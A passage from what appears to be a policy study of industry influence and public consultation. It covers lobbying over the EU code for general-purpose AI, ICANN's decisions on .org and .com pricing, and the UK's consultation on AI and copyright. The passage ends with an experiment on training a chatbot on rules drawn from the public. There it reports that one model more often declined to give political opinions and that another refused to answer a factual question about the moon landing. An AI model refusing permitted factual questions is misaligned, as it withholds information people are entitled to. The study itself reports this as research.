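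VeriSign's victory does not prove that the company had captured the board. The board argued that rejecting the service might deny users something useful, while critics predicted that the service would strengthen a monopoly. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, proving capture would require evidence that the decision harmed the public, that VeriSign's actions caused the decision, and that there was a pattern of similar decisions. Researchers would need to know what VeriSign said to directors and staff in private and what happened to prices and competition afterwards, and neither can be learned from records of who attended and how often they spoke.

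## Lobbying records and successive drafts of the EU code for general-purpose AI

Some of the requests that companies made privately about the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI are public, whereas outsiders don't know what VeriSign told ICANN's directors in private. Google and Microsoft sent papers about the drafts to German ministries and filed copies in the German parliament's lobbying register, so anyone can compare their requests with the three public drafts and the final text.

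General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can serve many purposes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires their providers to document them and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act leaves these duties vague, and the code spells them out while other bodies develop technical standards, as Torchio and Goodger explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025). Providers may sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or decline and show it another way. The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity" for formal European standards, although AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* uses the term for the benefit of signing the code.

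The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, ran the process. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. About 1,000 people took part. The unpaid chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and a final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. They did not need consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most participants disliked, whereas at WSIS a single government could delay agreement on a sentence.

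### Who could talk to the drafters

Most participants sent written comments on each draft and attended large online meetings. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers for the report *Coded for Privileged Access*. Participants said they could not unmute themselves or write in a chat during meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand on a polling platform, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes.

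Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, other participants never received the minutes they had been promised. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

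Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered, with a few dozen providers and some 350 other organisations taking part. But the chairs didn't decide by vote, so talking to them directly probably had more influence than holding a majority in the plenary. A large company could also assign several people to a 60-page draft, while many campaign groups relied on one or two people to follow everything.

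Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. A better defence is that the Act itself treats the groups differently. It lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics may only "support the process". Providers also know how their models work, and only they have to follow the rules. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some campaigners accused the organisers of privileging US companies, while others praised the inclusiveness but struggled with the speed and technical detail.

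Governments had their own ways to give input on the code. The AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, mostly advised, partly because it was still being set up when drafting began. The chairs also met members of the European Parliament in each round. The US government, which had no formal role, sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code.

The contractors were another possible route to influence. The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, to help run the process. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone was a Microsoft partner, that Intellera belonged to a company working with several model providers, and that the think tank had large technology companies among its paying members. Sources said the contractors also reviewed or summarised written comments, which could have affected what the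 chairs noticed. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. There is no public evidence that any summary was slanted, and checking would require comparing the summaries with the comments.

### What Google and Microsoft asked for in private

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and most of the people it quotes came from civil society, so its account of the meetings is probably one-sided. The lobbying papers are firmer evidence. Google's register entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (Lobbyregister, 2025), lists six papers sent to three German ministries and to members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. Microsoft's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften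 für künstliche Intelligenz* (Lobbyregister, 2025), lists papers sent to the economics ministry during the same process.

Google's filings include the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, in which several unnamed providers commented jointly on the second draft. Google sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft appeared. Corporate Europe Observatory noticed identical wording in some of Google's and Microsoft's demands and inferred that the two companies had coordinated. The joint paper makes that inference much stronger, because the providers described it as their "shared feedback".

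The companies complained that the code went beyond the Act and prescribed too much. Some of their examples are persuasive. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft objected to committing a fixed percentage of engineering hours, which could discourage a company from automating its tests. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it criticised detailed qualification requirements for internal evaluators, such as a PhD. Google's more sweeping one-page summary for members of parliament, *AI Act Code of Practice*, warned of compulsory external assessment at every step of development and called for a fundamental revision.

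These papers went to German officials, though, while the chairs wrote the code. The register doesn't record what the officials did with them. The companies presumably made the same arguments to the chairs in comments and workshops, but a match between a paper and a later draft doesn't show whether or how the paper influenced it. The chairs can't easily explain this, because they signed confidentiality agreements that last until July 2030.

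Three disputed provisions went through the drafts as follows.

| Provision | First two drafts, late 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | On the list of systemic risks to assess | On a list for "potential consideration" | Not on the compulsory list, but providers must consider rights risks when looking for systemic ones |
| External evaluation | Independent assessment of the most powerful models | Still required | Required, with exceptions |
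| Training data from third parties | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain information | No such duty |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibition on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Duty to use appropriate technical safeguards |

### Why discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft listed large-scale, illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The digital rights group CDT (2024) wanted both adjectives removed, partly because "large-scale" might lead providers to neglect harm to small minorities. In the second draft, the chairs kept discrimination on the main list but put many other risks to rights and society in a weaker category. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, says it asked them to add violations of fundamental rights at scale. The providers wanted discrimination taken off the list.

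The providers succeeded in the third draft. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, that draft left four risks that every provider of a powerful model had to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Providers had to examine other risks only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Campaigners objected in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that providers could then choose not to tell companies building on their models about the risks they had not selected.

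A detail in the joint paper weakens the obvious explanation, company pressure. The providers cited the chairs' own feedback form, which included an open question about possibly removing discrimination. So the chairs were considering removal before they read this paper, although the same companies might have suggested it in their comments on the first draft. The AI Office had also put a note in the second draft reminding readers that the Act defines systemic risk and suggesting that the subject might belong in separate guidelines.

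The legal explanation rests on that definition, which covers only risks specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. A weak model can also make biased decisions, so discrimination arguably falls outside the definition. But the definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), current and former members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act insisted that risks to fundamental rights and democracy were at its core. CDT also argued, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), that powerful models make existing risks worse because so many applications depend on them. The law allowed the chairs' narrow reading but did not require it.

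The providers' practical argument was that discrimination depends on how people use a model, which makes it hard to measure in the model alone. A month after the third draft, Microsoft used almost the same sentence about harmful manipulation and asked the chairs to make that risk optional too. The chairs refused, and manipulation is still one of the four compulsory risks in the final text. Microsoft made the same legal and practical arguments about both risks, but only discrimination became optional, so none of the three explanations is enough by itself.

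The chairs may have thought that more capable models are better at manipulating people, which would make manipulation fit the Act's definition more closely than discrimination does. They also faced more public criticism by then, which would have made dropping another risk harder to defend. The companies were probably supporting a change on discrimination that some of the drafters already favoured.

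The final text partly reversed the weakening. Signatories must work through a broader set of possible harms, including harms to fundamental rights, and identify any that are systemic for their model. This duty is stronger than considering items on an optional list, but the provider still makes the first judgment. In *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, welcomed the reference to democratic processes but called the language too vague to guide anyone. The lead members of the European Parliament were more satisfied and said the compromise retained core protections.

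### External evaluation survived the objections

Under the first draft, independent experts were already expected to assess the most powerful models, and the second draft specified when they should do this and what access they should get. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, wanted the code to make testing by qualified, independent third parties compulsory, according to its own entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister.

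In the joint paper, the providers proposed that the code encourage outside assessment rather than require it, and only when a provider lacked its own expertise and could not show that its model posed no additional risk. They called the second draft's demands for deep access to their models a "red line" because they feared for their security and intellectual property.

The chairs kept the requirement for external testing in the third draft, and in April Microsoft was still asking them to make it voluntary. All three explanations would have led us to expect a retreat. The companies pushed hard, and their legal argument was at least as good as the one on discrimination, since Microsoft could cite a recital in the Act that allows internal or external testing. Their practical objection was also real, because few organisations can test these models for the risks on the list.

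The final text requires providers to have independent outside evaluators test powerful models, with two main exceptions. A provider may skip this testing if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception addresses the shortage of evaluators without making outside testing optional. Providers could still use the exceptions to evade testing, especially by searching half-heartedly, but if companies had controlled the process, they would probably have secured a weaker requirement.

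The companies may also have cared less about external evaluation than about copyright. Someone at an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the resistance to external evaluation was far weaker than the resistance on copyright.

### Copyright moved in both directions

Developers train models on data they collect from the web and on datasets that others have assembled. The first two drafts required them to carry out copyright checks on third-party datasets. Google and Microsoft asked for this measure to be removed, arguing that it reversed the burden of proof, which in copyright disputes normally falls on the person alleging infringement. The joint paper added that, in practice, a public dataset may come with little information and nobody to ask.

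Writers, however, objected to bearing the burden of proof. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council pointed out that companies had used writers' works without asking and now expected the writers to prove the use. That is difficult when the training data are secret.

The third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about such datasets. The German book trade association, Börsenverein (2025), complained that the chairs had settled open legal questions to authors' disadvantage. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the chairs then removed the duty altogether from the final text. This is the clearest case in the code of companies asking for a deletion and getting it, though it happened in two steps and the companies had plausible legal and practical reasons for the request.

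Company pressure alone doesn't explain the changes to the code, because the rule on output became stricter after the third draft. Models sometimes reproduce protected text or images from their training data. The providers had asked the chairs to drop a measure against overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, because they considered it vague and beyond the law. The third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output, but Taylor Wessing notes that the final text contains an actual obligation to implement safeguards. The chairs also kept a contact point for copyright complaints, which the joint paper had called into question.

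Feasibility explains the pattern fairly well. A developer can install a filter on its own model but may be unable to learn where someone else's dataset came from. The law also helps explain it, since the Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law but does not explicitly require providers to investigate their suppliers. Company pressure can't be ruled out, because the chairs deleted a duty to make reasonable efforts that was neither impossible to fulfil nor obviously illegal.

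Authors also wanted to know which works developers had used for training. The Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content, and the code was supposed to cover this summary, but the AI Office wrote the template itself. It presented its preliminary ideas to participants once and let them comment in writing. The chairs therefore no longer handled one of authors' main concerns, but the resulting template binds all providers, whether or not they sign the code. *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice* (2025), by the authors' group Initiative Urheberrecht, criticises the final code for lacking a binding list of practical ways for authors to opt out of training.

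### After the third draft

Participants sent their last written comments at the end of March, and the public saw no new version until July. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), published ten days before the final text, that a few leading US companies had been given exclusive access to the latest version, along with bilateral meetings. Nemitz had just retired from the Commission, where he had been the director responsible for fundamental rights, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. Both wanted a strict code. They were well placed to know what was happening, but they did not name the companies or give a source.

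If they are right, the companies had a major advantage, because they could object to exact wording while everyone else was guessing. The duty on third-party data was deleted in this period. So was some of the detail about what risk assessment frameworks must contain, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. But the duties on infringing output and fundamental rights were strengthened in the same months. The results were therefore mixed, whereas the closed final stages at NETmundial and the UN's 2025 review of WSIS mostly weakened the texts.

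The chairs' public reasons are too general to explain individual changes. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they warned that including a suggestion did not guarantee it a place in the final text, and that unchanged passages might be ones they had not reached yet. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they said they had focused on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying. Industry had also asked for simplification, and the Commission's leaders were promising it. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), a trade association, was pleased that the chairs had "partially addressed" its concerns. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) found the text simpler and closer to the law, but still too bureaucratic.

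Companies also wanted different changes. After the third draft, the AI company Hugging Face complained in *EU AI Act* (2025) that weaker transparency requirements would hurt smaller developers. Hugging Face had been on the list for the provider workshops, so an invitation did not guarantee that the chairs would do what a company wanted.

The private papers make it easy to establish intent, which is usually the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. It is much less clear whether the companies' efforts caused the changes or whether the changes harmed the public. The strongest case for capture is the change to the rule on third-party data, which caused rights holders a definite loss. Even there, someone who thinks the original rule was unworkable could argue that the chairs took good advice.

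### Who signed and what it has meant

Twenty-six companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, were among the first to sign the code (Kroet, 2025). The Commission has since updated its list of signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The list names 21 companies that signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission does not explain why the number is lower. No Chinese developer is on the list.

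Meta refused to sign the code, calling the EU's approach "overreach" (Iyer, 2025, *Google says it will sign EU’s AI code of practice*). Its top lobbyist had said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation during the drafting, but then signed with reservations about copyright and trade secrets (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks*). Google lost nothing by threatening not to sign, and outsiders cannot tell whether the threat was sincere.

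The Act's obligations for providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Since then, a company's dealings with the Commission have depended on whether it signed the code. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign must report their own measures and are expected to explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that didn't sign it, such as Meta.

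Signatories have gained another channel to the regulator. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*, reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others joined a group, led by the AI Office, to discuss guidance and technical developments. A 2026 study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, summarised in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, argues that this kind of arrangement gives large companies a growing role in implementing the rules meant to govern them. Regular contact can help officials understand the technology, but civil society has no equivalent way to sign up.

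### Why a voluntary code gives companies a partial veto

The chairs could ignore a company's comments but couldn't make it sign the code. If every major developer had refused, the Commission would have had a detailed code that nobody followed. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would then be a joke, and expected the drafters to give companies just enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati complained that some people in the EU had come to measure success by whether large companies signed, which strengthened the companies' threat to refuse.

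How much a company can demand depends on what happens if it refuses to sign. Suppose one provider expects to spend €8 million proving compliance on its own, while another expects to spend €5 million. If following the code costs €7 million, the first signs and the second doesn't. Chairs who want both signatures have to bring the cost down to €5 million, perhaps by deleting rules the first company would have accepted. The Commission could get the same result by checking non-signatories more strictly, so that refusing costs the second company more than €7 million.

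The veto is only partial because the Act also binds companies that refuse to sign the code, such as Meta. The Commission can also write common rules if a code fails, or give an existing code general validity across the EU. Both powers make refusal riskier if companies believe the Commission would use them. In early 2025, companies had some reason to doubt that it would, because the Commission was promising to be friendly to innovation and the US government was threatening tariffs over European digital rules.

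Companies could also refuse part of the code. The chairs published it as three separate chapters, and the Commission let xAI sign just one. This makes it easier to reject a chapter, since a company that dislikes the copyright rules can still get the benefits of signing the safety chapter.

No other participant had leverage comparable to the companies' threat to refuse to sign. Reporters Without Borders, which wanted more protection against AI-generated propaganda and false information, walked out, and the drafting continued without it. Other groups stayed because they feared that the minimum standards would drop further if they left. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version, so the companies will be able to make the same threat again.

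## Case histories of near-unanimous opposition at ICANN and in the United Kingdom

The companies negotiating over the EU code could refuse to sign it, but most people who answer a consultation have no comparable leverage, even when nearly all of them oppose the plan. ICANN went ahead with two pricing changes in 2019 and 2020 despite thousands of objections. The British government, however, dropped its preferred policy on AI and copyright after respondents to its consultation opposed it just as heavily.

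### Lifting the price cap on .org

Public Interest Registry (PIR), a nonprofit, runs .org and charges registrars a wholesale fee for each name. Its 2013 contract with ICANN capped increases in that fee at 10% a year. ICANN's *Proposed Renewal of .org Registry Agreement* (2019) invited comments from 18 March to 29 April on a new contract without this cap. ICANN wanted .org to use the same standard contract as more than 1,200 newer domains, and argued that the market had matured.

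ICANN counted more than 3,200 comments. Muscovitch (2020), the lawyer for the Internet Commerce Association, a domain investors' group, counted more than 3,300 and calculated that 98.1% opposed the terms. On 30 June, ICANN signed the contract without the cap.

The investors had an obvious financial interest, since someone who owns 10,000 names pays $10,000 more a year for every dollar added to the fee. Their association offered an online tool that generated letters of objection. In an evaluation published by ICANN (2019), its ombudsman wrote that many comments "seem clearly to be computer generated".

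That is a good reason not to treat the total as a vote, but it does not rebut the arguments, and many commenters wrote their own comments. National Public Radio, the YMCA and other nonprofits complained that ICANN wanted "conformity for its own sake". A group representing association executives pointed out that operators of new domains had sometimes paid millions of dollars for them, while PIR only managed an existing one. Others explained that a charity can't easily leave .org if the price goes up, because it would have to reprint its materials and tell everyone its new address.

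### What the independent review changed

Namecheap, a large registrar that buys names at the wholesale price, challenged the decisions on .org and .info. ICANN's bylaws allow outside arbitrators to judge whether it has followed its rules. Hendrix, Kim and Siefarth (2022), in *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel*, found that ICANN had not. The bylaws require "detailed explanations of the basis for decisions", but ICANN's staff summarised the main objections fairly thoroughly and then repeated, almost word for word, the explanation they had given before anyone commented.

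Weinstein, the staff member responsible for negotiating the contracts, also prepared at least one of the summaries, the *Staff Report of Public Comment Proceeding* (2019) on .info. An organiser that wants to know whether objections are serious would do better to have them assessed by someone who has not already agreed the text with the other party.

The arbitrators also examined the economic evidence. ICANN's board had defended its decision to remove price caps on established domains by citing a preliminary 2009 study of new domains by the economist Dennis Carlton. In the final version, Carlton relied on those caps, arguing that they would help to hold down prices on the new domains.

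The panel ruled that the board should have made the decision itself instead of leaving it to staff. But it rejected Namecheap's claim of discrimination and took no position on whether .org needed a price cap.

Even this review could not establish whether the comments had ever put the decision in doubt. The arbitrators saw an email in which the negotiator called the caps a "potential hot topic", and another in which a colleague suggested a simpler public explanation because a careful one would stand out. But ICANN withheld almost all the papers on its deliberations as privileged legal communications. Staff briefed the board in January 2019, before the comment period opened, and again in June, but nobody took minutes at either briefing.

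The panel could declare a breach but only recommend a remedy. ICANN had to pay about $856,000 in administrative costs, mostly arbitrators' fees. Its board then hired another economist, Gregory Leonard. According to the board paper from ICANN (2024), Leonard concluded that .org lacked "substantial and durable market power", partly because its price had not risen since the price cap ended. Namecheap replied that the registries might be waiting for the dispute to end before raising prices. The board let Namecheap respond to the study but did not hold another public consultation.

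ICANN's board decided to leave the contracts without price caps (*Approved Resolutions*, 2024). Namecheap (2024) had already started a second case, arguing that ICANN had failed to remedy the breaches. Murphy (2025) reported in *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps* that a California court declined to force ICANN into pricing talks with the registries. Namecheap then gave up, Murphy (2026) reported in *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps*. The review therefore gave commenters a better explanation, five years late, but did not change the contracts.

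The protest may still have had an effect outside the contract. On 1 May 2019, two days after comments closed, PIR's chief executive promised the board that PIR would not raise prices "exorbitantly". Prices then stayed flat. Competition, PIR's nonprofit status and the pending litigation could each explain this, but if the protest prompted the promise, commenters got some of what they wanted without a change to the contract. The promise is a weaker protection than a cap because PIR decides what counts as exorbitant.

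### When ICANN kept the caps

ICANN had backed down on price controls before. Hendrix and colleagues describe how in 2005 it agreed a contract for .net that would have ended price controls after 18 months. After protests, it reopened the contract and added a 10% cap. In 2006 it proposed to drop the caps on .org and two other domains. More than 1,000 people and organisations sent over 2,000 comments, many of them opposing the proposal. The board told staff to renegotiate, and the caps stayed.

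This comparison is more useful than either case alone because both involved the same organisation and issue. It shows that ICANN does not always ignore mass opposition on prices.

One explanation for the different results is that the market had changed. Internet users had few alternatives to .org in 2006 and more than a thousand in 2019. ICANN made this argument, but in 2019 it had not published any analysis showing that charities regarded the new domains as substitutes. The other explanation is that ICANN was more exposed to legal and government pressure in 2006. Opponents had filed an antitrust suit over .com and .net the year before, and ICANN still depended on a US government contract, which ended in 2016. The panel's account does not show that either factor decided the matter, so it is hard to choose between the two explanations.

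### Nine thousand comments on .com

Verisign, which runs .com, had charged a wholesale fee of $7.85 since 2012. A proposed amendment to its contract would let it raise the fee by up to 7% in each of the last four years of every six-year period. At the maximum rate, the fee would reach $10.29 by the end of the first period. The domain had about 157 million names in 2020, so each extra dollar would bring Verisign roughly $157 million a year.

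The staff summary of comments on .com, Weinstein's *Staff Report of Public Comment Proceeding* (2020), counted 9,043. Roughly 95% concerned the price, and those were "nearly unanimous" in objecting to it or expressing concern. About 20 commenters were neutral or favourable.

Form letters explain less of the opposition to .com price increases than they did for .org. Weinstein identified over 1,000 comments from domain owners and nearly 200 from investors that used one template or a variation on it. Murphy (2020), in *9,000 people tell ICANN they don’t want .com price increases*, found almost 2,000 with the same subject line. Subtracting the higher figure still leaves about 7,000 comments, although registrars had also given their customers templates. ICANN staff described the campaigns and said that they had reviewed every comment individually, so on paper they did not dismiss the letters.

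ICANN's organised groups were less hostile than commenters overall. The ICANN Business Constituency (2020), which represents business users, generally supported the contract because it added public-interest commitments and $20 million for security work. Its members could accept price increases averaging about 4.5% a year.

Staff gave a different reason for accepting the price change. They said ICANN was not a price regulator and had to defer to the US Department of Commerce, which had relaxed its own limits on Verisign in 2018. ICANN had also promised in 2016 to negotiate in good faith to bring its contract into line with changes to the department's agreement. The Internet Commerce Association replied that the department had allowed an increase without requiring one. The association seems right, since the department said only that Verisign and ICANN "may agree" to higher prices. ICANN could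 therefore have bargained for less than the maximum.

Verisign was to pay the $20 million, and some commenters called it a payoff. ICANN staff denied any connection with the price. There is no evidence that the payment bought the increase, but it does show that the two sides were in unequal positions, because only Verisign had something to offer ICANN.

*A New Low for the ICANN Multistakeholder Process* (CircleID, 2020) complains that ICANN approved the amendment less than 24 hours after publishing the staff report. The speed suggests that the report made little difference, though someone could still have considered the comments in the six weeks since they had closed.

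When the .com contract came up for renewal in 2024, only 28 organisations or individuals commented, according to a later board paper from ICANN (2024). People may have had less to object to, or they may have concluded that objecting was pointless, so an organiser shouldn't take the lower number as a sign of consent.

Opponents prevailed in one other decision from the spring of 2020. PIR's parent organisation wanted to sell it to a private equity firm, and many of the same nonprofits objected. ICANN refused consent in April, about a month after approving the .com amendment. California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN as a nonprofit based in the state, had urged it to reject the sale two weeks earlier.

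### The British government drops its preferred option

In December 2024 the British government consulted on how copyright law should apply to AI training. UK law already allowed people to copy works for computer analysis without permission, but only for non-commercial research. The government preferred a wider exception that would let AI developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had opted out. The alternatives were to require licences in all cases, create a broad exception with no opt-out, or leave the law unchanged.

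The government received 11,520 responses. Of those sent through its online portal, 88% wanted licences in all cases and 3% supported the government's preferred option. On 18 March 2026, the government said that it no longer had a preferred option.

The government did not adopt the respondents' favourite option either, which was to require licences in all cases. Respondents were on the side that stopped a change, and may have helped to stop it, so the existing law stayed in force. Creators preferred that law to an opt-out, but it gave them no new way to find out which works a developer had used.

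As with .org, the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion. Writers, musicians and photographers had strong reasons to respond, and a large AI company could submit one response, just like an illustrator. Even so, a single photographer could have pointed out a practical weakness of the opt-out, that copies of a picture circulate on websites the photographer doesn't control.

### Four rival causes in the British case

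Crediting the consultation is difficult, first because the artists were also campaigning outside it. On 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios, and newspapers ran a joint front-page protest. Elton John and Paul McCartney also spoke out against the plan. The campaign probably generated many of the responses, so it makes little sense to treat the two as independent influences. The consultation also helped the campaign by giving it a stated government preference to attack and a closing date to organise around.

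Peers in the House of Lords also repeatedly amended a bill on data use to make AI developers disclose the copyright works they had trained on. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the amendments each time. The peers eventually let the bill pass without the amendments in June 2025, but the resulting Act required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. The government therefore had to take a public position by March 2026, but this requirement does not explain which position it took, since ministers could have used the report to defend the opt-out.

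Gaps in the economic evidence gave them another reason to hold back. It was hard to estimate how much AI investment an exception would attract to Britain or how much licensing income creators would lose. The consultation may have exposed some of these gaps. If so, it mattered because of the information it gave officials rather than the number of people who objected. But officials could also have found the gaps while preparing the assessment Parliament had demanded.

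The government had also replaced its technology secretary in September 2025. A new minister can abandon a predecessor's plan with less political damage, and might have done so even if the consultation had drawn much less opposition.

Internal advice written before and after the responses arrived would help separate these causes. Without it, the most defensible conclusion is that the consultation contributed to the retreat. It put the near-total lack of support on the official record, which made the plan harder to defend in Parliament and in the press. It is much less certain whether the plan would have survived without that record.

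### Who could make the decision costly

The cases differ in what opponents, or somebody who agreed with them, could do to the decision-maker.

| Decision | Opposition | Who could impose a cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| .org price cap, 2006 | Over 2,000 comments, many opposed | Possibly courts and the US government | ICANN kept the cap |
| .org price cap, 2019 | Over 3,200 comments, almost all opposed | Arbitrators, who could only recommend a remedy | ICANN removed the cap |
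| .com price, 2020 | 9,043 comments, nearly unanimous on price | Verisign and the US government, neither of which objected | ICANN allowed increases |
| UK copyright exception, 2024–26 | 88% of portal responses wanted licences in all cases | Peers, newspapers and well-known artists | Government dropped its preference but changed no law |

Domain owners could not vote out ICANN's board, and moving an established website to another domain is expensive. British ministers had to get bills through Parliament and face hostile newspapers. This difference fits the results better than the number of comments does, since the .com amendment drew almost three times as many comments as the .org contract and still went through.

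ICANN's bylaws require it to explain its decisions, much as US law required the FCC to explain its repeal of the net neutrality rules, but ICANN faces a much weaker penalty for ignoring that duty.

### How a privacy law broke the WHOIS deadlock

ICANN's dispute over WHOIS shows the effect a serious outside penalty can have. WHOIS was the public directory of domain owners, and ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish each owner's name, postal address, email address and phone number. Trademark lawyers, police and security researchers wanted to keep it open, while privacy campaigners and many registrars wanted to publish less. Stakeholders argued about it in a series of working groups from the early 2000s, and a proposal to hide some contact details failed in 2007.

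European privacy regulators had warned as early as 2003 that publishing all this information conflicted with data protection law, but ICANN left the directory largely as it was. The EU then adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from 25 May 2018 and raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. On 17 May 2018, ICANN's board adopted temporary rules that let registrars hide most personal data.

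Under the veto model, this broke the deadlock because failure to agree no longer preserved the old system. Until 2018, the data stayed public if stakeholders failed to agree, so trademark lawyers could refuse to compromise. After that, publication exposed registrars to large fines. The temporary rules could also last only a year, which gave everyone a deadline. Stakeholders then worked out a permanent policy on what data registrars should collect and who could ask to see it. They had real influence over those details, but European lawmakers had already made the old arrangement untenable.

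### How far a handful of cases can go

The two ICANN pricing decisions show that near-unanimous opposition does not always stop a plan, but they cannot show how often it does. These cases are well known because they are striking, while an organiser that quietly drops an unpopular idea after reading the comments rarely attracts a lawsuit or a headline. If 100 organisers faced overwhelming opposition and 60 backed down, most of the famous cases might still come from the other 40.

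The explanation based on penalties is also easier to apply once the result is known. After a retreat, one can nearly always find a court, a newspaper or a group of legislators that might have caused it. After a refusal, one can say that the opponents had no leverage, although Namecheap had enough money to keep a dispute going for more than five years. A fair test would list the possible penalties before each decision and predict the result, preferably for many decisions by the same organisation. ICANN's contract renewals would suit this test because they recur and the drafts and comments are public, but the sample would have to include renewals that attracted little attention.

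## Experiments that vary public input

Opponents choose which ICANN contracts to protest, so even a large sample of renewals couldn't fully separate the effect of comments from whatever made a contract controversial. An experiment avoids this problem by comparing two outcomes produced in the same way except for whether, or how, the drafter consulted people. This is hard to do with a treaty, which governments negotiate only once, but an AI company can train two versions of the same model on different rules.

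### A chatbot with rules from the public

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited members of the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on one another's proposals on Polis, an online platform, and most had to cast at least 30 votes before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 proposals and cast 38,252 votes.

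Anthropic then trained two models in the same way, except that one used the public's rules and the other used the company's own published rules, which it called a constitution. During this training, a model compares possible answers using written principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and further training favours the answers that fit them better.

The two sets of rules shared about half of their concepts. The public's rules put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad behaviour to avoid.

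| Measure | Model with the public's rules | Model with Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, from human ratings | 6.0 points, give or take 9.1 | 8.0 points, give or take 9.2 |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

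The bias test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, to check whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The gap was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. Human raters also found a small difference in how harmful the models were, but the paper labels that score inconsistently, so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

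The public's model matched the political opinions of every group of Americans 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model did, even though Americans had written its rules. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

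### What staff decided

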